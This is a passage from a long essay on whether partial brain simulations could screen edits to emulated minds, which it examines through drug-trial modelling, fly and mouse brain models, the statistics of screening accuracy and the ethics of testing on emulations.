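Such a model could still have helped to limit the dose. Modelling of PF-04457845 suggested that its benefit would level off at about 3 mg, because that dose already blocks nearly all the enzyme. The figure doesn't transfer directly to a different molecule, but the same calculation for BIA 10-2474 would probably have shown that 50 mg a day was far more than was needed to block the enzyme. Once nearly all the enzyme is blocked, a higher dose adds almost no benefit and increases the risk from effects on other targets.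 A sponsor who took this seriously might have stopped at a lower dose, even without knowing what the danger was.

The timing of the harm also matters, because a simulation of one dose, or one day, would have matched the volunteers' reassuring early results.

### Switching neurons on in a living fly

Drug trials test brain models indirectly, because a drug affects many kinds of cell at once. Optogenetics is much closer to a brain edit, because researchers make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then switch them on or off with light.

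Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used this method to check a model of the fruit fly's brain. The model has about 127,000 simple neurons wired according to the connectome. Each spike pushes the receiving neuron's voltage up or down in proportion to the number of synapses between the two, and a neuron fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. The model has only one free parameter, the strength per synapse, and the team took the rest from earlier work.

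In the largest test, they switched on 106 types of neuron one at a time, in the model and in living flies, to see which made the fly extend its proboscis to feed:

| | Fly extended its proboscis | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Most types don't make the proboscis extend, so predicting "no extension" every time would have scored 87%. More informatively, 10 of the 11 positive predictions were correct, and the model missed four of the 14 types that caused extension. Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91% agreed with the experiments, or 84% when this large screen is excluded.

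Some of the predictions were new. Researchers had suspected that one group of taste neurons attracted flies to low levels of salt. The model correctly predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not fully suppress it on strong sugar. The team also silenced neurons to test the model's predictions about which types were necessary for drinking water. The model was right about five of the six types it marked as necessary and four of five it marked as unnecessary.

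The misses have identifiable causes. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a neuron that has no other input changes nothing. In a real fly, many neurons fire all the time. A neuron type called Phantom causes feeding when researchers switch it on, probably because it silences a second neuron that had been inhibiting a third. In the model, the second neuron was already silent, so Phantom appeared to have no effect. The model also leaves out neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act far from any synapse, and another neuron type, Usnea, seems to work through them.

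Chemical signals of that kind also complicate predictions in the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that measured how activity spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The spread often differed from predictions based on the wiring diagram, because some signals travelled outside the synapses.

Newer fly studies add individual successes. In *The Drosophila connectome reveals axo-axonic synapses on descending neurons*, from April 2026, simulations indicated that certain neurons could boost an escape pathway. The researchers tested this in five flies by stimulating the pathway weakly enough that the jump and flight muscles responded only about 20% of the time. When they also switched on those neurons, the muscles responded nearly every time.

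All these experiments turn existing neurons on or off without changing the connections between them. *Connectomes*, a September 2026 review, notes that researchers can edit any connection in a simulation, but that changing individual synapses at scale in a living animal is still an aspiration. Until they can do that, nobody can directly check whether a model predicts the effects of rewiring.

### New images are not new wiring

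The most impressive predictions of brain activity in mammals are of responses to what an animal sees. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice watching videos. They trained a neural network on data from eight of the mice, then adapted it to new mice with much less data. They scored the model by the correlation between predicted and real responses, scaled so that 1 is the best any model could do given the noise in the recordings. With less than 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse watching videos, the model scored above 0.65 on new videos.

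It also worked on images unlike any in its training. After only 16 minutes of natural video, it scored above 0.55 on drifting striped patches. For neurons strongly tuned to lines at a particular angle, the model's estimate of the preferred angle was typically within 4 degrees of the real one. Researchers have since begun to use such twins for experiments too large to do on animals. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, from November 2026, screened more than a million images per neuron. The paper acknowledges that its conclusions rely heavily on predicted responses.

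An operator could not use this kind of twin to test an edit, because none of its parameters represents a particular synapse. Its internal layers learned whatever mapping from images to responses fit the data, so weakening one of its connections would not show what happens when a mouse loses a synapse. The mice were also only watching, so the model covers little of how they use what they see.

Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, show that a good fit to normal activity can be misleading. They compared a standard network, which could connect its neurons in any way, with one constrained by biological rules. The main rules were that each neuron either excites or inhibits all its targets, and that inhibitory neurons connect only within their own area.

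The researchers began with two artificial circuits, each with an area A and an area B. B sent signals back to A in only one of them, but their normal activity was almost identical, so only switching B on or off could distinguish them. A standard network and a biological one each learned from normal activity alone, then had to predict how often A would respond once the researchers interfered with B. The standard network fitted normal activity slightly better, but its predictions of the change were wrong by an average of 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the biological network.

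The team then used recordings from mice that had learned to lick a spout after a touch on a whisker. Experimenters had switched off six brain areas, one at a time, and counted how often the mice still licked. The standard network again fitted normal trials better, but it predicted the change in licking less accurately, with an average error of 21 points against 16 for the biological network.

The rules helped because researchers switch off an area by using light to excite its inhibitory neurons. In the standard network, a neuron that should be inhibitory may excite some of its neighbours, so the simulation goes wrong at the first step. Even with the rules, the 16-point error is large. If switching off an area really cut licking by 30 points, a typical prediction might be 14 or 46. The biological network also tended to underestimate the effect in three of the six areas, which is more dangerous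 for a safety screen than overestimating it.

Much more detailed simulations exist. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, from January 2026, reproduces experiments in which researchers stimulated or damaged parts of the cortex, and comes with tools for editing individual connections. *Iso-orientation bias of layer 2/3 connections*, from the same month, matches the average response of the visual cortex to light shone on its surface. Both results are encouraging, though the experiments were done before the simulations.

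### Stimulating a monkey's visual cortex

Researchers are studying personalised brain models as an aid to planning epilepsy surgery. Such models might also help choose where to stimulate a brain. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues tried this in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), using two macaques with electrodes in a region involved in recognising objects. A monkey saw an image and then chose which of two other images matched it. The team simulated many combinations of electrode and image, picked those with the largest predicted effect on the monkey's choices, and tested them.

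In the first experiment, predicted and observed shifts correlated at 0.58 in one monkey and 0.53 in the other, so the model accounted for roughly a third of the variation. But stimulation did not shift the monkeys' choices significantly overall. In the second experiment, which had more electrodes to choose from and only one monkey, stimulation did shift choices in the intended direction, but the correlation fell to 0.09, which is no evidence of prediction. Mehrer and colleagues say they did not run further tests because signals from the implants were fading. They also did not compare the electrodes and images they selected with random ones, so the model may have contributed little to the shift in the second experiment.

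The researchers also tried to picture what a person would see during stimulation. They simulated a strong current in a part of the model that responds to faces and converted the resulting activity back into an image, which showed a second face in place of a cat's tail. A patient with epilepsy had described something similar in 2017. When doctors stimulated a face region in his brain, he saw illusory faces on whatever he was looking at. The resemblance is striking, but it rests on a few selected pictures, and the doctors knew what the patient saw only because he could tell them.

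## How a screen's accuracy changes the number of harmful tests

A partial brain model used as a screen would make mistakes, as heart-cell models and animal tests do. The number of harmful edits that reach a whole mind depends on how often the screen is wrong and how many of the proposed edits are harmful. Nobody has measured either for brain edits, so the rates in the following example are invented.

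### One screen and 1,000 edits

Suppose operators propose 1,000 edits, of which 900 would harm the emulated person and 100 are acceptable, so the base rate of harm is 90%. The screen catches 765 of the harmful edits (a sensitivity of 85%) and passes the other 135 (a false pass rate of 15%). It also passes 85 of the acceptable edits and wrongly discards 15.

If an operator then ran all 220 surviving edits on whole minds, 135 of them, or 61%, would do harm. The share is this high despite the screen's 85% sensitivity because the screen misses 15% of the 900 harmful edits, which is more than the 85 harmless edits it passes.

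The screen still prevents a great deal of harm. Without it, the operator runs 9 harmful tests for every acceptable edit found. With it, the figure is 135 ÷ 85, or about 1.6. In general,

harmful tests per acceptable edit = (harmful ÷ acceptable among the proposals) × (false pass rate ÷ pass rate for acceptable edits)

which here is 9 × (0.15 ÷ 0.85). Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, use the same relation, turned upside down, for drug development. They count good candidates as "positives", so their false positive is a false pass.

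The first bracket in the formula has nothing to do with the screen. The same screen gives very different results on different sets of proposals:

| Acceptable edits per 1,000 proposed | Acceptable edits passed | Harmful edits passed | Harmful share of tests | Harmful tests per acceptable edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 425 | 75 | 15% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 85 | 135 | 61% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 148.5 | 95% | 17 |

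The harm per acceptable edit in the first row is one-ninth of that in the second. To get the same reduction by improving only the screen, its developers would have to lower the false pass rate from 15% to under 2%.

Operators may also propose more edits if screening takes little effort. At a false pass rate of 15%, an operator who screens 6,700 proposals of the same quality runs about 900 harmful tests, as many as if they had tested the original 1,000 without a screen. They would, however, find far more acceptable edits.

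### Two screens with the same blind spot

A second screen could catch many of the 135 harmful edits that passed the first. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, about 72 acceptable and 20 harmful edits pass both, and the harmful share drops to 22%.

Two brain models are unlikely to make unrelated mistakes. Both might leave out neuropeptides, the signalling molecules whose absence probably explains one of the fly model's misses. If half of the 135 false passes do their damage through neuropeptides, the second screen passes all of those and 15% of the rest, which leaves 78 harmful edits beside the 72 acceptable ones.

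| Screens | Acceptable edits left | Harmful edits left | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 85 | 135 | 61% |
| Two, with unrelated mistakes | 72 | 20 | 22% |
| Two, sharing a blind spot | 72 | 78 | 52% |
| Three, sharing a blind spot | 61 | 69 | 53% |

The third model in the last row makes the shortlist slightly worse. Nearly all the remaining harmful edits are ones it cannot detect, so it discards more acceptable edits than harmful ones. Scannell and Bosley found the same effect in their calculations, where a second test can lower the share of good candidates if its results closely follow those of the first but only weakly track the real outcome. They conclude that researchers should not call a model valid merely because it agrees with other models.

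Drug companies already try to vary their screens. They normally test a drug on rats and on a non-rodent species, usually dogs or primates (Magee, 2025, *The 90% myth*). This helps catch harms that one of the species shares with humans, but both tests will miss a harm that depends on a uniquely human protein. For brain edits, a second model built from different data, with different simplifications, would be more useful than another version of the first. However, each screen with its own independent errors also rejects some acceptable edits.

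### A better screen or more candidates

Most screens give each candidate a score, and the operator chooses the cut-off for passing. Predictive validity is how closely those scores track the outcome that matters, and Scannell and Bosley measure it as a correlation. At a correlation of 1, the screen ranks candidates perfectly, and at 0 its scores are useless.

In their basic model, scores and true quality both follow bell curves. Applied to the 1,000 edits, with the best 100 acceptable and the top 220 scorers going forward, it gives roughly these results:

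| Correlation | Acceptable edits passed | Harmful edits passed | Harmful tests per acceptable edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 198 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 180 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 54 | 166 | 3 |
| 0.83 | 85 | 135 | 1.6 |

The invented screen therefore has a correlation of about 0.83, which is generous. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues note in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* that when researchers repeat some laboratory tests, the correlation between the original and repeated results is below 0.7.

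Suppose the operator wants only one edit and picks the one with the highest score. The highest of 1,000 scores is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. In standard deviations above average, that edit's expected true quality is 3.24 times the correlation between score and true quality, which is 0.97 for a correlation of 0.3 and 1.30 for a correlation of 0.4. Raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the chance that the chosen edit is acceptable from about 37% to 51%.

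An operator with the weaker screen could compensate by screening more edits. To reach 1.30, the top score would have to average 4.32, which takes about 75,000 candidates. Raising the correlation by 0.1 has the same effect here as screening 75 times as many edits.

Scannell and Bosley found that, over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation between a test's scores and the candidates' true quality by 0.1 improved the shortlist more than testing ten times as many candidates. In some cases it could offset a hundredfold difference in the number tested. When the correlation is very low, testing more candidates hardly helps. Scannell and Bosley also compared single tests with chains of tests, assuming that a tenth of candidates are good and each test passes its top tenth. One test with a correlation of 0.9 found a good candidate for every 14 screened, while two tests at 0.7 needed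 33 and three at 0.6 needed 70.

Scannell and colleagues wanted to explain why the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, while laboratories became able to test vastly more molecules. They hypothesize that companies had little reason to keep using the most predictive disease models once those had led to good treatments, so research moved to diseases with worse models, and the loss of accuracy cancelled out the gain in speed. They give antibacterial drugs as an example. Researchers who tested a few hundred compounds on infected animals around 1930 had more success than companies that tested some ten million compounds against isolated bacterial targets around 2000.

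The mathematics is sound given its assumptions, and other distributions often gave similar results. The historical explanation is harder to test because regulation and competition from existing drugs changed over the same decades. The argument also applies mainly when good candidates are rare, around 10% or less, because if half of all proposed edits were acceptable, even a mediocre screen would produce a decent shortlist.

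Developers can seldom tell whether they have raised a screen's correlation with outcomes from 0.3 to 0.4. They would need roughly 600 candidates with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Speed and cost are much easier to measure, which may be why laboratories have so often improved those instead.

### Why the best scores are suspect

A candidate can score well because it is good or because the model overestimates it. In the bell-curve model, the share of a top score that comes from real quality is, on average, the square of the correlation. At a correlation of 0.4, that share is 16%, and the other 84% is error in the candidate's favour. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it affects any search that keeps the highest scorers, even if the errors are random.

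An operator looking for a pain edit might score each version by how much it reduces the response to injury and how little it changes anything else. If the brain model shared the fly model's simplifying assumption that neurons stay silent unless excited, an edit that strengthened the inhibition of a supposedly silent neuron would appear to have no side effects. In a working brain, that neuron might fire constantly and be important. The search would therefore favour edits whose side effects the model cannot show.

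In the example of 1,000 edits, suppose nine of the 135 false passes exploit such an error and receive perfect scores, while every acceptable edit loses a point or two for a small, tolerable side effect. An operator who tested all 220 edits that passed the screen would find 61% of them harmful, while one who tested only the ten with the highest scores would find nine harmful.

Running a simulation again does not reveal the model's systematic errors. Scannell and Bosley simulated test methods whose results combined the real outcome with a signal specific to the method. When the method's own signal dominated, the results were consistent but predicted the outcome poorly. Searching through more candidates can lead to a worse choice when a few of the model's errors are larger than any real difference between candidates, because a larger search is more likely to find the candidates with those errors.

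Operators could reduce the danger by using the score only to rule edits out, then choosing at random among the rest. They could also check the final candidates on a different model that was not used in the search. But if they start adjusting edits until they pass the second model's check too, the search will select for that model's errors as well.

### Rare harms and missing harms

Some edits might hurt only a few of the minds that receive them. If the chance of harm is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this result, called the rule of three, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A researcher who sees no cases of a particular side effect in 300 patients can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 1%. With 3,000 patients, the limit is 0.1%.

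The result is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that treating the limit as an estimate can make a side effect not seen in the trials look more common than it is.

By the same rule, to show with 95% confidence that a screen passes fewer than 1% of harmful edits, its developers would have to test it on about 300 edits already known to be harmful, and it would have to catch every one.

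Simulation allows much larger samples, because a computer can run a million virtual patients. If none of them has a fatal heart rhythm, the rule of three gives an upper limit of three in a million for the model. That limit carries over to people only if the model can produce the harm and does so at the right rate. If a drug destroys the liver in one real patient in 100, a million real patients would include about 10,000 cases, but a model that leaves out liver damage will show none, however many virtual patients it runs.

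*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions whenever a trial reports no harm: how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they studied for how long. A large simulation can follow many virtual patients for a long time, but researchers who rely on it haven't checked for any harm that its model leaves out.

Animal tests can fail in the same way. The FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) describes TGN1412, an antibody that researchers gave to monkeys at up to 500 times the planned human dose without ill effects. In 2006 it caused a life-threatening immune reaction in all six volunteers who received it. The antibody's target works differently in monkeys, so testing more of them would probably not have revealed the danger. Laboratories now test for this reaction using human blood and immune cells.

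### What a 90% failure rate measures

The FDA estimates that over 90% of drugs that pass animal tests never win approval, which is about right. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) combined 25 publications in *Need for NAMs* and found that about 91% of drugs entering phase 1 in the 2000s and 2010s failed, much the same as in the 1960s. Newer estimates of the success rate vary. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a reprint of Beasley's Reuters story, puts it at about 12%. pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling* reports 6.7%, down from 10.4% in 2014, while IQVIA (2026) describes success rates as steady.

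These figures describe the drugs that passed animal testing, like the 61% in the edit example, so they depend heavily on the base rate and are not the error rate of the testing itself. If the invented screen, with its sensitivity of 85%, were applied to 1,000 drugs of which only 19 were good, it would pass about 16 good drugs and 147 bad ones, and 90% of the drugs that passed would go on to fail. A coin toss would give the same failure rate if 100 of the 1,000 drugs were good, so the failure rate alone is not enough to distinguish the screen from a coin toss.

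Success rates differ greatly between diseases, as we would expect if they depend heavily on the candidates. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* gives 19.1% for blood diseases and 4.5% for respiratory ones. Animal safety tests are broadly similar for both, so they probably don't explain most of the fourfold gap.

Drugs also fail for reasons that a safety test does not address. Magee, writing for a group that defends animal research, follows 100 candidates from the start of animal testing. Sixty enter human trials, and 6 of those reach the pharmacy. Of the other 54, about 26 don't work at a safe dose, 15 are too toxic, 8 are poorly absorbed or miss their target organ, and 5 fail for commercial reasons. On these figures, toxicity stops a quarter of the drugs that enter human trials.

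Filipova and colleagues, several of whom belong to organisations that promote or develop non-animal methods, attribute about 77% of failures to biology, including lack of effect. They count this against animal testing because companies use animals to test whether drugs work as well as whether they are safe. That is a fair criticism of preclinical research as a whole, but the figure does not measure how many dangerous drugs the safety tests miss.

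To calculate that, researchers would need to know what the rejected drugs would have done to people. Magee asserts that the 40 stopped candidates would have killed or seriously injured volunteers, but no volunteers took them. Some of the 40 may have been harmless to humans, and a few might have been good medicines. *Six decades of evidence*, which takes the other side of the debate, also acknowledges that these data are missing.

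Researchers can compare animal and human findings for drugs that reached people. *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* describes an industry consortium's comparison of 182 drugs. According to *Six decades of evidence*, animal tests had a sensitivity of 48% and a specificity of 84%, so they missed about half of the harms that later appeared in people. When animals showed no harm of a given kind, people showed none 86% of the time.

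Magee uses that last figure to argue that animals predict safety well, but the base rate makes it much less impressive. The consortium's figures together imply that people showed no harm in about 80% of the comparisons, so a test that never flagged anything would have been right that often. *Pre-clinical animal models are poor predictors of human toxicities*, a study of 108 cancer drugs, found only 50% for the measure Magee uses. Part of that difference probably comes from the drugs, since cancer treatments often cause side effects at the doses patients need.

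A screen can also be much more accurate for some kinds of harm than for others, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* cites a Japanese analysis of 142 approved drugs in which animal tests had detected about 70% of effects on the blood but fewer than 30% of effects on the nervous system.

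## Does the medical precedent hold for brain edits?

A supporter of the screening proposal can admit that every screen makes mistakes and still point to medicine as a precedent. The argument has five premises:

1. Virtual trials have predicted what happened to real people.
2. Brain edits resemble the cases in which they did.
3. A partial brain model can show the harms that matter, such as suffering or a changed character.
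4. Its developers can check how accurate it is.
5. An operator may therefore run an edit that passes the screen on a whole mind.

Writers on brain emulation have mostly asked how people should treat emulated minds, and seem to have said little about whether simulated patients are a precedent for testing brain edits. The premises are therefore a reconstruction, and the objections, replies and verdicts, except those from a named source, are inferences.

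### Virtual trials have predicted some human outcomes

This premise is true of some trials. The CiPA team froze its heart-cell model before running it on 16 drugs, and the model ranked their risks well. Engineers use the diabetes simulator to reject pump algorithms before anyone wears the pump. A critic can answer that most other matches between virtual and human results came after the teams could see the human results, and that teams publish matches more readily than failures, so nobody knows how often virtual trials are right.

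The screening proposal needs a kind of prediction that has a good record and covers brain edits, even if virtual trials are not right in general. The best records are for physical effects such as the heating of a pacemaker lead, for drug levels in the blood, and for failures that begin inside one type of cell. Predictions about psychosis or pain are closer to what an edit does, but they have a limited record. In the blinded test of a schizophrenia model, the modellers predicted only about half the real rate of motor side effects for one of the two drugs. The medical precedent therefore supports screening only for edits whose harms resemble the well-predicted ones.

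### An edit is more exact than a drug

Medicine's successes relied on well-tested laws, outcomes that doctors could measure soon after treatment, and plenty of human data. For brain edits, there is no data from edited minds and no agreed way to measure how much an emulated person suffers.

In other respects an edit is easier to predict than a drug. A drug may hit unintended targets, which is probably how BIA 10-2474 killed a volunteer, whereas an edit changes only the numbers the operator lists. The operator can also copy the partial model directly from the emulation, with exactly the same neurons, connections and equations, whereas a virtual patient only approximates a real one. The partial model may still be a poor model of the biological person, but the screen only has to predict the emulation.

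Errors then come from leaving out the rest of the brain. An operator could record every signal that the rest of the brain sends into the region during an ordinary day, and replay the recording to the cut-out. The unedited cut-out would then behave exactly as the region did in the whole emulation. But after an edit, the region sends out different signals. In a whole brain, the other regions would respond differently to those signals, while the recording stays the same.

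A simple loop gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose a region responds to an outside signal and to feedback from the rest of the brain:

response = gain × (signal + feedback share × response)

The feedback share is how much of the region's own response comes back to it. Solving for the response gives

response = gain × signal / (1 − gain × feedback share)

With a signal of 1, a gain of 1 and a feedback share of 0.5, the response settles at 2, so the recorded feedback is 1. The cut-out keeps receiving that same feedback whatever the edit does:

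| Gain after the edit | Response in the cut-out | Response in the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 (no edit) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 38 |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | Grows without limit |

Real neurons cannot fire without limit, so in a real brain the last row would look more like a seizure. The numbers are invented. Brains also have inhibitory feedback, which would make the cut-out overestimate an edit's effect. But where feedback is excitatory, the cut-out's errors are much larger for edits that strengthen connections than for those that weaken them. This is a reason to trust a screen more for the pain edit than for the memory edit. An operator can reduce the error by adding more of the loop to the model, but some loops run through much of the brain.

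### The three edits in M15's table

M15, the drug-modelling guideline that the FDA issued in June, has no authority over emulations, but its assessment table is a useful test of whether an operator knows what the model is for. The main entries for the three edits might look like this, though nobody has made these ratings officially:

| Entry | Lower the gain of a pain pathway | Raise working-memory capacity | Increase loyalty to an employer |
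|---|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Does the edit reduce pain without other serious harm? | Can the person hold more items in mind without other serious harm? | Is the person more loyal without other serious harm? |
| Context of use | A model of the pathway from the spinal cord to the first brain regions it reaches is the only test before a whole mind. | A model of the areas that hold items in mind is the only test before a whole mind. | Nobody knows which regions the model should contain. |
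| Model influence | High, because there is no other evidence | High, because there is no other evidence | High, because there is no other evidence |
| Consequence of wrong decision | High: unnoticed injuries, dulled feelings | High: runaway firing, confusion | High: a changed character, in a person who may no longer object |
| Model risk | High | High | High |
| Model impact | High, because no standard exists for testing edits | High, because no standard exists for testing edits | High, because no standard exists for testing edits |
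| Technical criteria | The response to a standard injury signal halves, strong signals still get through, and responses to touch and temperature stay the same. | The circuit holds two more items for ten seconds and falls silent on cue. | None that a partial model could meet |
| Appropriateness | Reasonable for failures of the pathway, poor for changes in mood | Doubtful, because the areas exchange signals with much of the brain | No case for using the model |

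All three edits are rated high risk, but the technical criteria distinguish them. An operator cannot set these criteria for loyalty without knowing what activity to measure, so the loyalty edit fails at the planning stage, before any simulation.

For the pain edit, an operator could narrow the question to whether strong injury signals still get through. The partial model is enough to test that, but an edit that passes could still leave the person miserable.

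### Harms that a partial model can show

Like the arrhythmias that heart-cell models detect, some harms from a pain edit, such as the loss of signals that warn of injury, would start inside the part that the operator models. Other harms might start outside it. After lobotomies in the 1940s and 1950s, some patients with severe pain said that they still felt it but no longer minded, and many patients became apathetic. A model that left out the frontal lobes would have shown neither change.

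An operator could instead look for neural signs of suffering. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) considers this for Emma, an imaginary emulation. Her makers build her from thousands of people's brain scans and adjust her by trial and error until she is useful and obedient. They could try to block the brain states that accompany pain in humans. But Emma would spend much of her training in states well outside the human range, where neuroscientists might not be able to tell whether she was suffering. She might also undergo "alien harms", which humans cannot experience or imagine. Bradley and Saad doubt that disabling her pain centre from the start would solve the problem, because it would probably impair her in other ways.

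A pain edit makes such signs of suffering even harder to use. If the sign is activity in the pathway that the edit weakens, it will fade whether or not the suffering does. The operator would need a sign from a part of the brain that the edit does not change, and evidence that that sign still tracks suffering after the edit.

Testing a loyalty edit on a whole mind would not solve its main problem either. Emma's makers adjust her until she holds her values deeply and they feel authentic to her, which Bradley and Saad call brainwashing. She would probably tell any tester that she was content. An operator who measured only contentment and performance would have no reason to discard the edit, because it worked as intended. Someone has to decide whether an edit's aim is acceptable before anyone simulates it, and a good simulation result does not help with that decision.

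### The missing comparator

Medical researchers check virtual trials against past results in people, such as the dangerous heart rhythms of patients who had taken some of CiPA's drugs. M15 notes that validation with independent data can be essential for some uses of a model, and a high-risk use with no other evidence is presumably one of them. The hardest problem for the argument from precedent is that the first brain edits have no past results. Operators can get them only by running edited minds, which is the step that the screen should make safer.

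An operator who ran only the edits that pass the screen would not learn what the rejected edits would have done, just as drug companies do not learn how their rejected drugs would have affected people. To measure what share of harmful edits the screen catches, the operator would have to run some of the rejected ones. Drug companies at least have decades of results from drugs that reached patients.

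Evidence from disease and surgery can fill part of the gap. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves without noticing, and surgeons have cut pain pathways in the spinal cord to relieve cancer pain. A pathway model that couldn't reproduce these effects would be a poor screen. But neither disease nor surgery strengthens a chosen set of synapses by 10%, and no patient's history shows what a loyalty edit would do.

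Researchers can run more precise tests on animals, such as switching on chosen neurons in a fly, but they cannot yet rewire a living brain at scale. If they had an emulated animal, they could make any edit to it, but the result might not carry over to humans and the animal might suffer.

*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) discusses a check that does have a comparator, the person whose brain was scanned. Testers would compare the emulation's firing patterns with measurements from real brains, then compare its scores on psychological tests with the original person's. In the N-back test, for example, people watch a series of letters and respond when one matches the letter shown N steps earlier. The aim is to match the person's scores, even low ones, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

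Linssen and Koene warn that no agreed set of tests exists and that passing even a comprehensive set would not prove accuracy. Being uploaded might itself change someone's personality, which is a reason to do the first tests straight after the upload. They also note that a model may not predict well outside the purpose it was built for, and an edit is likely to take it outside that purpose.

An edit deliberately changes some of the emulation's functions, so those functions should no longer be judged by how closely they match the original. For everything else, the operator can compare the edited emulation with the unedited one. After a memory edit, for example, the person should do better on the N-back test but still recall the same childhood events and care about the same people. Only a whole, awake person can take these tests, so the operator can use them after the screen but not as part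 of it.

### What emulation offers that medicine lacks

An operator could observe everything in an emulated brain, because every spike is already stored in the computer or available to record. By comparison, Koene (2025), in *From Structure to Self*, describes techniques for recording from every neuron in a few small animals, such as larval zebrafish, though recordings still fell short of that in late 2025. Understanding the data is harder than collecting it, because researchers cannot yet, in general, read meaning from spikes, as Linssen and Koene note. An operator could see exactly which neurons had changed without knowing whether the person felt worse.

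A second advantage is that an operator can repeat a run exactly. Suppose an edit lowers average pain by 5 points on a scale where people's scores have a standard deviation of 20. A clinical trial would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. An operator could instead use paired runs, as virtual trials do, starting both from the same saved state and editing only one. However, small differences in brain activity probably grow, so even a trivial edit might soon make the two runs diverge. The operator would need repeated pairs, including some with trivial edits, to tell an edit's lasting effects from this divergence.

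Operators could also correct the partial model after every test on a whole mind by comparing its predictions with what happened in each neuron. Developers of the diabetes simulator revised its handling of low blood sugar five years after the FDA accepted it, while an emulation operator might make a similar correction in a day. But each correction requires another run of a whole mind, and mild edits may reveal little about severe ones. In the loop example, raising the gain from 1 to 1.01 raises the response from 2 to 2.04. A straight-line extrapolation to a gain of 1.9 would give a response of about 5.6, but the true response is 38. An operator who raised the gain in small steps would see the response grow by more each time and could stop early.

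These advantages could make a screen for brain edits improve much faster than most medical models have. But before the first edited mind runs, an operator can use them only to check the model against unedited brain activity. A model that fits normal activity well may still predict the effects of an edit poorly.

### Copies of one mind are not a cohort

Someone with a single emulation could make 1,000 copies and edit them all, but the copies would share one person's wiring, so they would be a sample of one as evidence about other people. Suppose an edit harms one person in 20 because of how that person's brain is wired. Among 1,000 different people, it would harm about 50. If the operator tested 1,000 copies of one randomly chosen person instead, there would be a 95% chance that the edit harmed none of them.

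Copies of one person could show how an edit affects that person when tired, angry, busy or bored. Medicine uses digital twins for similar questions. If the edit is only for that person, testing it on the copies covers the right population, although each copy may be someone who can be hurt.

A real cohort would need emulations of many different people, all of whom had agreed to take part. Medical modellers can discard implausible synthetic patients without harming anyone, but an implausible virtual mind might be a person in severe confusion. Emma, whose makers begin with values averaged across thousands of brains, is still in states that resemble dreaming or psychosis after the equivalent of several million years of processing. It would be safer to vary only the partial models, for example by running a pain edit on several hundred versions of the pathway.

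### What a pass would justify

If an edit passes a good screen, ethical questions would then arise. *Can software suffer?* (2014), the publisher's summary of Sandberg's article, lists them, including whether emulations can suffer and when it is right to "kill" or "revive" one. Sandberg proposes a principle of analogy, under which people would judge what they do to an emulated animal by what they may do to a real one. According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he suggested in a 2013 talk that people assume an emulation could have the same mental processes as the original. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues more generally that two beings can differ in moral status only if some relevant difference between them justifies it.

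Sandberg's assumption is cautious, because it may be impossible to prove whether software suffers. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg recommends giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. Either measure would alter the emulated brain, so researchers would first have to find out whether it worked. If it did not, they might cause severe pain while believing they had prevented it.

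By analogy, an operator testing edits on an emulated mouse would need the kind of permission that researchers need for a real one. *The Interests of Digital Minds* describes the British system, in which the project, each researcher and technician, and the laboratory all need licences. Applicants for a project licence must weigh the project's harms and benefits. A screening result would be one piece of evidence in such an application and would not itself give permission.

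Sandberg thinks people should treat an emulated human as having feelings and rights even if they are unsure that it does. Operators might also owe care to damaged emulations, including some that cannot express their wishes. A failed edit could therefore leave an operator responsible for a person whom nobody knows how to help.

Bradley and Saad think doubt about consciousness is a poor excuse for ignoring such duties. They consider it reasonable to put at least a 50% probability on Emma being conscious and having moral interests, and unreasonable to put less than 1% on her interests being comparable to an ordinary human's. At one stage of her story, she and her copies go through about 10 billion subjective years of testing. Even a 1% probability implies an expected 100 million subjective years of testing on someone whose interests are comparable to a human's.

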